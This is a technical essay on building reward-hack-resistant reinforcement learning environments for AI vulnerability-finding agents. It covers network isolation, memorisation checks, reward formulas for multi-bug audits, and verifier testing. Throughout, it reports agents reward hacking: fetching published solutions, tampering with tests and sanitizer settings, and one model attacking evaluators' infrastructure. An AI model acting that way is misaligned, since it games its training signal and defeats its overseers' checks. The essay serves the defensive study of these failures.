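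In a crash-rewarded task, package access is a leak if the registry carries the target. An agent that can install a newer version of the image library's package gets the fixed build, and the source package may include the regression test. Cursor's setup denied network access by default and allowed only package registries, which Jain describes as a best-effort control. A local mirror that excludes the target and holds only packages from before the fix is stricter. The designer then has to guess which tools agents will want, though trial rollouts will soon show what they try to install.

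Islo Labs tested network rules with its *reward-hack-bench*, which contains four tasks from SWE-bench and four from Cybench. Each task's prompt points the agent to a way of fetching the published solution. Each attempt gets one score for passing the task's own test and another from a language model that reads the transcript and judges whether the agent retrieved and used the solution. Islo Labs reports that Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on every attempt with an open network, and that the right network policy reduced this to zero without hurting honest solutions.

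The prompt suggests the cheat, so the first result shows that the model will take an offered shortcut but doesn't measure how often it would find one. Islo Labs' *reward-hack-bench-control* has the same tasks without the suggestion, to measure that. The claim about honest solutions has little support, since a policy that prevented one honest solution in ten could easily go unnoticed in eight tasks. The result is still a useful check that the network rules work when an agent is trying to fetch an answer.

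CAISI reports that models' performance fell by about 15% when the evaluation company Scale AI blocked access to one site, Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks.

CAISI also advises evaluators to state in the prompt exactly the rules they mean to enforce. Its earlier prompt for CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known vulnerabilities, forbade looking up any additional information about the vulnerability, although the evaluators thought it reasonable for an agent to download the source code. The new prompt allows that but forbids looking up detailed analyses or exploit code. A similar rule for the image library might be: "You may use the project's sample files to learn the format. You may not search for an existing input that triggers this bug."

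Training can teach a model to break an unenforced rule, because rollouts that break it earn the reward more often than rollouts that follow it. Xiaomi combined its instructions with network isolation. Before reinforcement learning, it also trained the model on examples in which the model notices the faulty reasoning behind a hack and returns to the task. After the cleanup, and with confirmed hacks given zero reward, confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout the final run. This figure includes only hacks that Xiaomi's audits detected.

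Agents may also attack the isolation itself. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that one model, given a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, used an outside service to try to get into the evaluators' infrastructure. This is another reason to remove tasks without a working solution, such as those whose binary already contains the fix. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face over several days, according to METR (2026), an evaluation organisation that investigated it. The Decoder reports that the agents were trying to get a benchmark solution.

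### Does the model remember the reproducer?

Most targets in these tasks are open-source projects whose code, bug reports and tests have been public for years, so a model may have seen them in training. The risk is probably highest for reproducers in readable text, such as a short script for an interpreter, because developers paste those into bug reports and test files. A binary image rarely appears in training text unless somebody wrote it out as a list of numbers.

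Wang and colleagues tested whether models relied on memory by splitting CyberGym's tasks at each model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Models that did should do better on bugs that became public before the cutoff. Few of the bugs from ARVO were recent enough for this test, so it depended on the 139 bugs that Wang and colleagues had added.

| Model | Bugs from before the cutoff | Bugs from after the cutoff | p-value |
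|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) | 0.77 |

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if bug age made no difference. None of the gaps is statistically significant, and three of the four models did slightly better on the newer bugs. GPT-4.1 triggered 5 of the 142 newer bugs without any description of them, the same 3.5% rate it reached on the full set.

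The test could easily have missed a moderate effect of memorisation. GPT-4.1 solved 8 of the newer bugs, but would have solved about 14 at its rate on older ones. With counts this small, the gap could be due to chance or memorisation. Newer bugs may also differ in difficulty, which the comparison can't separate from memorisation.

Wang and colleagues gave two further arguments against contamination. They first argued that success rates were low across all models, but this is no longer true, since GLM-5.3 passed 85.3% of the tasks in the run that Ding and Wu audited. They also argued that reproducing a bug takes reasoning that nobody publishes. The reasoning is indeed unpublished, but the reproducer is public, and an agent that remembers a short one can skip the reasoning.

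The date split also can't be repeated for newer models. CyberGym's most recent bug became public on 21 April 2025, so if a model's training data run past that date, the benchmark has no newer tasks for comparison.

*Sifting the Noise* (2026), which studied agents that decide whether a security tool's warnings are false alarms, checked for memorized answers in three ways. The first check gave each of three models only the name of a test case and asked whether the case was vulnerable. The models scored between 49.8% and 51.6%, no better than chance. The second searched 15,636 transcripts for phrases such as "I've seen this before" and found none, but this is weak evidence because a model can use a remembered answer without mentioning it. The third tested an agent on code from five OSS-Fuzz projects whose bugs and fixes were 10 to 12 months newer than the model's training cutoff, and the agent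 still performed well.

The first of these checks adapts well to crash tasks. The designer gives the model the project's name and the bug description, without the source or any tools, and runs whatever file it writes. A crashing input is much harder to guess than a yes-or-no answer, so a success would be stronger evidence that the model already knew the input. It wouldn't prove it, though. The description in the `ReadMNGImage` task, for example, is so specific that a model that knows the file format might build the image from general knowledge.

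Another approach is to change the program and see whether the score changes. *RustMizan* (2026) asked four models to find the vulnerable lines in Rust programs, then repeated the test on altered versions. Changes that didn't affect the programs' behaviour moved the score by only 0.5 points on average, which suggests the models weren't relying on memorised answers. To check that the test could detect memorisation, the project fine-tuned three open models on the original benchmark. Their scores rose by 47 to 72 points, and fell by 44 to 77 points on the altered programs.

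This control makes the result more convincing than a plain comparison, but it used heavy, deliberate contamination, which is easier to detect than partial memorisation of a bug report. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that contamination in large reasoning models can be concealed. A clean result therefore makes memorisation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

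Reinforcement learning alone can also make the policy memorize reproducers, because the tokens it reinforces include the script that wrote the crashing file. If the crash needs only half a dozen bytes, the policy might eventually produce them from the task text alone. A designer can check for this by holding out some bugs from the same projects. If success rises on the training tasks but stays flat on the held-out ones, the policy is memorizing reproducers.

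### Bugs the model cannot have seen

The most direct remedy for memorisation is to use bugs made public after the model's training cutoff. *JavaVulBench* (2026) applies this to benchmark scores by dividing the known vulnerabilities, for each model, into a "risky" group that appeared before the cutoff and a "clean" group that appeared after, so readers can see the score on the clean group alone.

The supply of new bugs limits this remedy. After strict filtering, Wang and colleagues collected 139 usable bugs from almost nine months, or about 16 a month. Under the earlier estimate, each of Xiaomi's training steps used about 63 bug-finding tasks, so four months of new bugs would fill one step. New bugs are better kept for measuring progress, with training done mostly on older ones. They also don't stay new, because the next model's training data will include them. And they help only if the agent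 has no network access, since a recent bug may have been discussed at length in public.

Newly found, unpublished bugs are safer still, and agents can now supply some of them. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 projects, the two models together found 25 previously unknown vulnerabilities. But developers need to know about such bugs to fix them, and Wang and colleagues promised to withhold the inputs only until a patch appeared or 90 days had passed. Training on an unfixed bug would also teach the model to crash software that people are using. Planted bugs avoid that problem because no released program contains them.

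The designer can slow the spread of the answers, whatever their source. CAISI suggests that benchmark developers share solutions only on request, or protect them against automated collection, to keep them out of training data and out of reach of models under test. For a crash-rewarded environment, this means publishing the tasks without the reproducers, which makes it harder for other researchers to check that the tasks work.

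A designer can also alter the program so that the known reproducer no longer works. The changes have to be different from those in a bug-spotting test. Renaming every function in the image library would confuse a model that remembers where the bug is, but the remembered file would still crash the program. The change has to affect the input format. In the row decoder, the designer could swap the order of the two bytes in each pair:

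```c
uint8_t value = next_byte(in), count = next_byte(in);   /* was: count, value */
```

Suppose the public reproducer contains the pair 20, 7, meaning twenty pixels of value 7. The altered program reads it as seven pixels of value 20, which fit in the row, so it doesn't crash. The equivalent pair is now 7, 20. An agent that remembers the old file could convert it, but it would first have to study the row decoder, which is much of what the task is meant to teach.

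Each altered program needs the same change in its fixed build, its sample files and its stored reproducer, and then must be tested again. The alteration also makes general knowledge misleading. For example, a decoder for a standard format would no longer read standard files, even though knowing the format helps find real bugs. It therefore seems best to alter only some of the training tasks and compare success on the altered and original versions. A large gap would point to memorisation, as it did for the deliberately contaminated models in *RustMizan*.

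The last remedy is for the verifier to compare each rewarded file with the public reproducer and treat an exact match as suspicious. An agent can easily avoid a match, for example by changing the colour of one pixel, which gives a different file with the same crash. Honest agents will also often arrive at the same bytes when the input is very short, and about a third of CyberGym's reproducers are 100 bytes or shorter.

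A better comparison uses only the free bytes, meaning those whose values don't affect the crash. Reproducers usually contain some because fuzzers build them from random changes. Before training, the designer can find the free bytes by changing one byte at a time and replaying the file to see whether the crash changes, which takes 200 replays for a 200-byte file. An honest agent has no reason to choose the same values, so a submission that repeats dozens of free bytes almost certainly comes from the reproducer. The designer can leave out runs of zeros and bytes from a sample file that both the fuzzer and the agent started with, since these can match without copying.

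Subtracting reward when a submission matches a known crashing input would be a mistake. Rollouts that copied the file and changed bytes irrelevant to the crash would keep their reward, and training would make that disguise more common. It is more useful for the verifier to drop the matching rollout from the update and alert the designer, who can then read the transcript to see whether the file came from a folder, a website or no visible source. If there is no visible source, the model probably remembered the file, and the designer should remove the task from the training set or change its format.

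## How should reward be given when a program has many bugs?

The checks described so far decide whether a crash comes from one chosen bug. Real programs have many bugs, and the image library now has four: the empty comment, the overlong run, the unchecked literal copy and the read past the end of a truncated file. If a designer rewards any crash, the policy learns to submit the empty comment every time. If the designer rewards only the overlong run, an agent that finds the literal copy bug earns nothing. If the task text names the bug, the agent no longer has to search the program, which is much of what a bug finder needs to learn.

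### Why the easy bug wins

Suppose each rollout submits one file. The file crashes the program with an empty comment in 90% of rollouts and with an overlong run in 5%, and it is a harmless image in the other 5%. If any crash earns a reward of 1 and a harmless image earns 0, the average reward is 0.95, so both kinds of crash get an advantage of +0.05 and the harmless image gets −0.95. Training therefore reinforces the empty comment 18 times as often as the overlong run.

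A small model shows the effect. Treat the policy as a choice among the three outcomes, where each outcome has a score and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and advantage $A_i$, a small policy-gradient step changes its probability by

$$\Delta p_i \propto p_i\Bigl(p_i A_i - \sum_j p_j^2 A_j\Bigr)$$

For the overlong run, the bracket is about 0.003 − 0.038. This is negative, so the run's probability falls even though it earned the same reward as the empty comment. With a step size of 1, the three shares move from 90%, 5% and 5% to about 90.6%, 4.8% and 4.6%. If small steps continue until only 0.5% of rollouts fail, the overlong run's share falls below 2%. By then, every rollout passes in almost every group, and the policy has nearly stopped learning. A language model is more complicated because attempts at the two bugs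 share many steps, such as reading the source, so reinforcing one may also help the other.

Brumley reports that every leading model returns to the easiest bug in this way and then stops improving. His talk gives no figures, but the arithmetic is consistent with his claim.

Rewarding only the overlong run pushes the policy in the right direction, since that file gets +0.95 and every other file gets −0.05. However, 44% of groups of 16 would contain no success and so provide no training signal.

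### How much to tell the agent

Brumley objects to naming the bug because the vulnerable function often fits entirely into the model's context window, the text it can consider at once. Xiaomi does name the function, which is reasonable because it trains agents to reproduce described bugs rather than search for them. It regards reproducing bugs as the skill underlying exploit development.

The AI Cyber Challenge took a middle course in 32 of its 48 scored challenges, asking only for bugs introduced by a given code change. According to *SoK*, the changes that contained planted bugs ran from 163 to 1,407 lines, in projects of 16,000 to 4.9 million lines, so they narrowed the search considerably but still left substantial work. The finalists found 22 planted bugs that a plain fuzzer had missed, and 15 of them were in these challenges.

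This format also handles old bugs, because the verifier can replay each file on the program as it was before the change. If the change in the image library is the one that added literal mode, the empty comment crashes both versions and earns nothing. The format never reveals to the agent which function contains the bug.

### Brumley's audit task

Brumley's own proposal is to stop defining the task by one bug. In what he calls an audit task, the agent looks for all the vulnerabilities in the program:

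1. The agent submits several inputs. Nobody tells it how many bugs the designer knows about.
2. The verifier replays each input and marks those that don't crash the target as invalid.
3. It groups the remaining crashes by stack trace, so that two inputs for the same bug count as one discovery.
4. It adds any bug that was missing from the reference set, which Brumley calls D*.
5. It computes recall, the share of the reference set that the agent found, and precision, the share of the submissions that were good, and multiplies them.

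Brumley doesn't give a complete formula. One reading is

$$R = \frac{|F|}{|K \cup F|}\times\frac{V}{N}$$

where $K$ is the set of known bugs, $F$ the set of distinct bugs the agent found, $N$ the number of submissions that count and $V$ the number of those that are valid. Recall makes it worthwhile to keep looking after the first crash, and precision discourages the agent from submitting everything it has.

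In the earlier group of 16, suppose the designer knows of only two bugs, the empty comment and the overlong run. Fourteen rollouts submit only the empty comment and get a reward of 0.5 each, one submits both bugs and gets 1, and one finds nothing and gets 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the rollout that submitted both bugs has an advantage of +0.5, and the fourteen that submitted only the empty comment have an advantage of zero.

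### How duplicates change the score

Now suppose the designer knows three bugs: the empty comment, the overlong run and the literal copy. An agent submits four files:

- an empty comment;
- another empty comment followed by different rows, which hits the same bug;
- a run of 20 pixels in a 16-pixel row;
- an ordinary image that doesn't crash.

It has found two of the three bugs, so recall is 2/3. Precision depends on what the designer does with the second empty comment.

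| Treatment of the duplicate | Precision | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a valid submission | 3/4 | 0.50 |
| Leave it out of the count | 2/3 | 0.44 |
| Count it as a wrong submission | 2/4 | 0.33 |

If duplicates count as valid, an agent can exploit them. Ten more empty comments would lift precision to 13/14 and the reward to 0.62, because the extra copies dilute the one failure. Counting duplicates as wrong prevents this but creates a milder problem. Suppose an agent has submitted the overlong run and isn't sure whether the literal copy is a separate bug. Submitting the copy would gain 0.33 if it is and lose 0.17 if it isn't, so the agent would withhold it whenever it thought the chance was below one in three, even if the bug was real. Leaving duplicates out avoids both problems.

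If the agent's fourth file had instead been a truncated image, the agent would have found a bug that the designer missed. The reference set would have grown to four bugs, of which the agent found three, so the reward would have been 0.75 with duplicates left out. A grader with a fixed list of three bugs would have counted the truncated image as a mistake and given a reward of 0.44.

The growing set still undervalues discoveries. An agent that has found $k$ of $n$ known bugs raises its recall by $1/n$ if it finds another known one, but only by

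$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}-\frac{k}{n} = \frac{n-k}{n(n+1)}$$

if it finds an unknown one. With two of three bugs found, the gains are 0.33 and 0.08. An agent that has found all three known bugs gains nothing from a fourth, and has a small reason not to submit it, since a failed replay would lower its precision.

The designer can repair this by waiting until all 16 rollouts in a group have finished and scoring them against one pooled reference set. Suppose every rollout finds the empty comment and the overlong run, and one also finds the truncated image. With separate reference sets, that rollout gets 0.75 and the others get 0.67, so its advantage is +0.08. With the pooled set, the others drop to 0.50 and the advantage rises to +0.23. Pooling also ensures that the same work gets the same reward within a group, whichever rollout the verifier scores first.

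Hiding the number of bugs has a limit too. Brumley wants the agent to consider that there may be none, because an agent told that a bug exists tends to look for exactly one. But he also has the designer reproduce at least one bug in a program before using it, so an agent trained only on such programs will learn that there is always a bug to find. Teaching it to report nothing would require programs with no known bugs, which nobody can guarantee are free of bugs.

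### What the AI Cyber Challenge paid for

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge added up points for distinct bugs, with no recall term, so an unplanned bug was worth as much as a planted one.

Submitting the same bug again earned no extra points and didn't count against accuracy. But only the last input for a bug scored, so sending a second one halfway through the time allowed cut the maximum for that bug from 2 points to 1.5. Repeated patches did count against accuracy, because the organisers treated any patch they didn't select for scoring as inaccurate.

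If the four files from the image library were sent at the start, they would earn 2 points for each of two bugs. The duplicate doesn't affect the score, and the ordinary image counts as one failure against two successes. This gives an accuracy multiplier of 0.988, which lowers the total from 4 points to 3.95. Under the audit formula, the same failure reduces the reward by a third.

DARPA also used duplicates to test patches. It called all the inputs that hit one bug "variants", pooled them across the teams and the organisers, and required a patch to stop every one. A patch for the row decoder with the incomplete check, `count > width`, would stop a single run of 20 but not two runs of 12, so it would fail if any team had submitted the latter. A training run collects such variants without extra work, since hundreds of rollouts attack the same bug, and the designer can use them to test the fixed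 build.

The rules affected how the teams built their systems. According to *SoK*, all seven finalists submitted each new crash immediately after filtering out repeats, mostly with stack traces, sanitizer signatures or hashes of the input. They were more cautious with patches because duplicate patches, unlike duplicate crashes, lowered accuracy. Four teams computed the smallest set of patches that covered all their crashes, and one of those waited at least an hour before submitting in case a better set appeared.

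*ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, says that false submissions significantly degrade the score. The accuracy multiplier was milder than that suggests, but accuracy still decided second place. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before penalties, but lost 16.3 of them and finished third. *SoK* traces most of Theori's losses to bursts of bad submissions on a few challenges.

These engineers were responding to written rules, whereas a policy in training would respond through trial and error. Repeats can also pile up by accident when they carry no penalty. After its scheduler ran out of memory, team Lacrosse's system produced little except more than 1,200 inputs for a single planted bug. A training environment that replays every file three times would need more than 3,600 runs to confirm that one bug, so an audit task needs a cap on submissions.

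### Counting the bugs

When the reward depends on the number of distinct bugs, an agent can exploit the rule for grouping crashes. Brumley groups them by stack trace, as crash-reporting systems do, but one bug can produce many traces. If the verifier counts nine stray signatures of the overlong run as new bugs, an agent that has found one of three known bugs appears to have found 10 of 12, and its recall rises from 0.33 to 0.83. With a pooled reference set, the nine false bugs also lower the score of every honest rollout in the group.

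Grouping crashes too coarsely hides distinct bugs. In the competition, five separate heap overflows in one JSON-parsing function of shadowsocks, a network proxy, differed only by line number, so systems that grouped crashes by function merged them. Whether they are five bugs or one mistake made five times is partly a matter of definition. The organisers counted five, but some teams recognised the pattern and fixed all of them together, including ones they had never triggered.

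Grouping crashes by the repair that stops them avoids many of these errors. DARPA combined crash-based grouping with what it called "designed-patch deduplication", which presumably means checking which of the organisers' patches stops a crash. For the image library, a designer would keep three builds, one with only the comment parser repaired, one with only the run check repaired and one with only the literal copy repaired. A crashing file belongs to the bug whose repair stops the crash, whatever the stack trace looks like.

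A file can trigger two bugs at once. An image with an empty comment and an overlong run crashes all three of these builds, because repairing the comment parser lets the program reach the row decoder, where the overlong run crashes it. The file would then seem to have triggered an unknown bug. The designer therefore needs a further build with every known bug repaired, and only a crash in that build is a candidate for the reference set. The repairs must be complete, because two runs of 12 would still crash a build with the incomplete check and be mistaken for a new bug.

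### Paying less for bugs that every rollout finds

An audit task still gives the same reward for the empty comment as for the overlong run. A designer can lower the reward for bugs that earlier rollouts found, an option Brumley's talk doesn't discuss. The simplest version gives each bug a weight of 1 minus the share of recent rollouts that found it. In the example with one file per rollout, the reward would then be 0.1 for the empty comment and 0.95 for the overlong run.

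| What the rollout submitted | Share of rollouts | Advantage if any crash pays 1 | Advantage with the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty comment | 90% | +0.05 | −0.04 |
| Overlong run | 5% | +0.05 | +0.81 |
| Harmless image | 5% | −0.95 | −0.14 |

Discounting the reward for bugs that are found often reverses the policy's drift towards the easy bug. As the overlong run becomes common, its reward weight falls, and the policy should settle at a mixture of the two bugs.

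The discount has two drawbacks. First, it gives the most reward to whatever is rare, including the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier counted a stray signature of the empty-comment bug as a new bug, that signature would earn 1 instead of 0.1, so the policy would have ten times the incentive to produce one. Second, the discount teaches the policy that null-pointer crashes are nearly worthless, but such a crash may be the only bug in the next program. A minimum weight limits this damage.

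### Repairing the shallow bugs

The alternative is to fix the easy bug. Once most rollouts find the empty-comment bug, the designer adds a null check to the comment parser and continues training on the repaired library, where any remaining crash can earn the full reward. The designer has to make the fix in the agent's source and binary as well as the verifier's builds. If only the verifier's builds had the fix, agents would keep finding the bug in their own copy and get no reward for it.

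Repairing a shallow bug can also uncover others. One fuzz harness in the competition, for the Java PDF library PDFBox, contained four timeout bugs and two that exhausted memory. According to *SoK*, one shallow timeout kept firing and blocked the fuzzer from reaching two deeper bugs, and no team tried patching it to get past it. An agent with a scratch copy could patch the shallow bug locally to explore further, as long as its final file avoids that bug on the original build.

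A designer could first run a fuzzer to find out which bugs are shallow. *SoK*'s fuzzing baseline, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours per harness, found 30 of the 40 planted C bugs but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The finalists' systems alone found another 22 bugs, which suggests that the bugs that are easy for a fuzzer differ from those that are easy for a language model, so trial rollouts by the model itself are a better guide.

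Each repair requires rebuilding the program and retesting the remaining reproducers, and an incomplete repair leaves a variant of the old bug to be found again. I would still prefer repairing found bugs to discounting their reward, because with repairs the reward for a given file on a given build never changes. Keeping some tasks in their original form would stop the policy from forgetting how to find the simple bugs.

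### Who confirms a bug that the designer didn't know?

The best evidence that off-target crashes deserve attention comes from the previously unknown bugs found through CyberGym, some in its benchmark runs and some in open-ended searches of current projects. Wang and colleagues traced the causes by hand.

| Where the crashes came from | Crashes | Distinct, previously unknown bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Files that crashed CyberGym's patched versions | 759 | 9 |
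| Free search by GPT-4.1 | 16 | 7 |
| Free search by GPT-5 | 56 | 22 |

Four bugs appear in both of the last two rows, so there are 34 distinct bugs in total. The nine in the top row had been in the software for an average of at least 969 days. GPT-5 also did better than GPT-4.1 at reproducing known bugs. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that reproduction is a good proxy for discovery, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence for that.

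Few of the 759 files still crashed the latest release, so most off-target crashes were not new discoveries. That matters less in training than to a maintainer, because a bug that was real in the pinned version is good practice even if developers have since fixed it.

In the free search, 72 crashes led to 29 confirmed finds, so a verifier that rewarded each crash as a new discovery would have given more than twice as many rewards as it should have. Automatic tests can first check that a candidate crashes in every replay, produces a full sanitizer report with its top frame outside the harness, and still crashes the build with all known bugs fixed. A person then reviews each group of similar crashes once, however many rollouts produced it.

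In the meantime, the designer can leave the rollout out of the update, as with one that has an unknown signature. DARPA similarly gave neither points nor a penalty for a crash caused by a fault in the harness. However, a rare bug may not be found again. If 1% of rollouts find the bug, a group of 16 has only a 15% chance of finding it again. The designer can save the transcript and use it for supervised fine-tuning once a reviewer has confirmed the bug.

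*SoK* counts 25 unplanned bugs in the competition's final, more than the 18 that Brumley mentions, and every finalist found at least one. The organisers reported the bugs privately to each project, with the crashing input and advice on a fix, and withheld the details until the bug was fixed or 90 days had passed. If an environment rewards unknown bugs, its operators have the same duty whenever a file still crashes the current release, and they need enough staff time to do this.

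## How can designers find the remaining loopholes?

Any of the checks described so far can contain a mistake, and a policy that makes about 1,000 bug-finding attempts per training step may well find it before the designer does. The simplest defence is to run the checks on files whose correct verdict the designer already knows.

### Testing the verifier with known answers

For the image library, the basic tests would look like this:

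| Submission | Correct verdict | Mistakes that a wrong verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The stored reproducer, a run of 20 pixels | 1 | A binary built after the fix, the wrong sanitizer, a wrong reference signature |
| An empty file | 0 | A rule that counts any non-zero exit status, a container that fails to start, a harness that reads the first byte without checking that there is one |
| An empty comment, which triggers a different bug | 0 | A rule that accepts any crash, or a fixed build that also repairs the comment parser |
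| Each of these files, many times | The same every time | An unstable crash, or a time limit that depends on how busy the machine is |

The designer should submit these files the way the agent does, by writing them to `/answer`. Running the stored reproducer directly on the harness would skip the code that copies submissions out of the workspace, and a permissions error there could give every rollout a reward of 0. The Qwen Team at Alibaba (2026) uses a similar test for coding environments in *The Verification Horizon*, keeping a verifier only if it fails the buggy repository and passes the repaired one.

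An empty file doesn't get past the signature check, so the designer should also submit a sample image that the library decodes normally.

Ding and Wu's audit showed that a crash from another bug can earn the reward. Designers can test for this with ARVO by running the reproducers for a project's other bugs on each task. ARVO averages about 20 bugs per project, so this would take roughly 115,000 replays if the projects were equally large, or 160 machine-hours at five seconds each. Only reproducers that crash the vulnerable build are informative, because the other bug may not exist in that version. When one earns the reward, a person has to compare the two bug reports, because OSS-Fuzz sometimes holds two reports of the same defect, in which case the reward isn't an error.

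To check repeatability, Xiaomi runs the tests of its coding tasks eight times and requires all eight outcomes to match, both before and after the reference patch. With eight crashes in eight runs, we can be 95% confident only that the true crash rate is at least 69%, compared with 86% for the 20 runs suggested earlier. Some runs should be on other machines while the cluster is busy, since a timeout that never occurs on an idle machine may occur during training.

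Designers can make more test files by altering the stored reproducer. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tested graders of scientific tasks in a similar way, turning correct outputs into 780 wrong ones by scaling them, shuffling rows, cutting them short or inserting invalid numbers. On 5 of 40 tasks, the grader accepted a clearly wrong answer. One grader checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so a table with invalid numbers in its other fields earned the full reward. Attacking models had not cheated successfully on any of these five tasks.

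In the image library, the designer could shorten the run to 16 pixels, which exactly fills the row, or keep the run of 20 and break the checksum. A third file could end right after a count. All three must score 0, and the third would expose the weakness in a rule that compares only the crash type and function.

The designer should repeat these tests after every change to the environment, because mistakes in the software around a verifier often raise no error. Rajan found two such mistakes in the audit's own code. One script looked up exploits by their position in a file that a later run had regenerated, so 19 of the 20 exploits it targeted were not the verified ones. Another script applied the parts of a patch that fitted, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. A crash verifier that looked up its reference signatures by position could make the first mistake and check rollouts against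 another task's bug. Repeating the tests would reveal this before training started, because the stored reproducers would fail.

### Paying an agent to cheat

Known files catch only the mistakes a designer has thought of. To find others, Xiaomi ran a hack agent in environments that had already been through the leak cleanup. The agent's job was to earn the reward without doing the task. Xiaomi gave it examples of exploits from early experiments, such as recovering a solution from a cache or from a preinstalled copy of the project. The agent tried these, searched for new ones, and found many that Xiaomi had not seen during training. Xiaomi then tightened the cleanup and the access rules and ran the agent again. It repeated this for several rounds, as each exposed further weaknesses, until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

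Xiaomi describes this process for coding tasks, where the main danger is a leaked fix. For the image library, the hack agent would instead have to try to earn the reward with a file that doesn't exploit the missing length check, or one it didn't construct itself.

The attacker should also get the verifier's source code. Rajan attacked several 2026 benchmarks twice, first showing the attacker only what a normal agent sees, then also showing it the tests. On two of them, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and Terminal-Bench-Science, the attacker beat 3 of 129 tasks, and only after reading the verifier. A policy in training doesn't see that code, but it can learn about the same gaps from the rewards of thousands of rollouts.

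Xiaomi's stopping rule is weak evidence that no loopholes remain. Each round removes the exploits that this particular agent can find, so the process ends with a clean result whether the environment is sound or the agent has run out of ideas. The number of attempts also matters. Suppose all the crash tasks share a loophole that an agent stumbles on in 1 of 500 attempts. A hack agent that makes 100 attempts will miss it with probability

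$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{500}\right)^{100} \approx 82\%$$

whereas the 1,000 or so bug-finding rollouts in one training step will hit it at least once 86% of the time. If the other 15 rollouts in that group fail, the one that hit it gets an advantage of +0.94.

A designer can estimate how reliable a clean result is by leaving, say, ten known loopholes in the environments before the last round. If the hack agent finds six, it would have had about a 40% chance of missing an unknown loophole of similar difficulty. Using a different model for the last round also helps, because the earlier cleanup wasn't adapted to how that model searches. Xiaomi kept auditing transcripts throughout training instead of relying only on its stopping rule.

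### How much the result depends on the attacker

Rajan measured the effect of a stronger attacker using 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports in Python projects. The attacking model saw the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran each patch in the task's container and counted it as an exploit only if it passed the tests and behaved differently from the reference patch on at least one probe input.

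| Attacker | Tasks that accepted a patch with different behaviour | Tasks where the difference showed on an input from the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference patch, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

One accepted patch for Django set its security variables only for the exact file names used in the test. The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch that differs from the reference elsewhere may be a valid alternative.

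These rates describe what a determined attacker can get past the tests. To see what ordinary agents submit, Rajan examined 873 rewarded patches from the data used to train an open coding agent, and a model reviewer classified 6.9% as wrong fixes. No person checked those classifications, and two other model reviews of the same data found shares between 6.4% and 10.5%.

None of these percentages carries over to crash tasks. In a coding task, the agent writes the program and the verifier tests it on a limited set of inputs, so the agent can write a program that recognises those inputs. In a crash task, the verifier supplies the program and the agent supplies the input, so that kind of cheating isn't possible. But the verifier can accept a real crash from the wrong bug. The nearest figure for that is Ding and Wu's, also 6.9%, which comes from a model that was trying to solve the tasks. An attacker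 searching for off-target crashes that the verifier accepts would presumably find more, and a stronger attacker more still.

The methods do carry over. One is to check whether the attacker really cheated. When Rajan withheld the reference patch, 28 of the 91 passing "exploits" turned out to be the proper fix. Without this check, the weaker attacker's exploit rate would have been 28.6% instead of 22.4%. A hack agent working on the image library might similarly build an overlong run and report it as a hack, and the canary would then show that the agent had found the reference bug.

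The other is to run every repair. After finding an exploit, a designer may ask a model to write a stricter test. Of the 105 model-written tests that gave a clear result on the reference patch, 65 (61.9%) failed it, so they would have rejected a correct solution. A model judge could not replace running the tests. In one configuration, the judge reported that 7 of 8 exploitable tasks had been repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

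For a crash task, the repair might be a model-written canary or a narrower fixed build. The designer should check that the stored reproducer still passes and the exploit now fails, which takes a few seconds. The test files should also include variants of the reproducer, such as the file with two runs of 12, which a canary copied from an incomplete fix would wrongly reject.

Repair is feasible under these conditions. Rajan later required each new test to accept the reference solution and reject the wrong patch, and obtained such tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one training set. But even after maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing SWE-bench Pro V2, Rajan's attacker beat 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

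### Which shortcuts still pay after hardening?

An audit before training can't show what the policy will try later, so designers also need to monitor rollouts during training. The Qwen Team did this in coding environments that it had already hardened by removing later commits from the version history and disabling the network for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review checked for seven behaviours. The table gives the share of rollouts that showed each behaviour and the test pass rate of those rollouts, compared with a pass rate of 60.0% for all rollouts. The last column gives an equivalent for the image library.

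| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate | Equivalent in the image library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the version history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% | Searching for a later commit to `row.c` |
| Changing tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% | Editing the stored crash report |
| Changing test settings or the test environment | 8.3% | 41.5% | Changing the sanitizer options |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% | Steering any crash into the named function |
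| Planning around how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% | Working out which exit codes count |
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% | Copying the stored reproducer |
| Looking up information about the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% | Reading the public bug report |

Rollouts that retrieved a solution had a pass rate 12 percentage points above average and accounted for about 5% of all passes. The first five behaviours were associated with below-average pass rates, which the Qwen Team takes as a sign that hardening had reduced the advantage they gave.

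That reading is plausible, but the figures can't confirm it. Agents may start tampering when a task is already going badly, which would lower the pass rate even if tampering helped. Training can also reinforce a shortcut that usually fails, because it may work on a few tasks where honest attempts don't.

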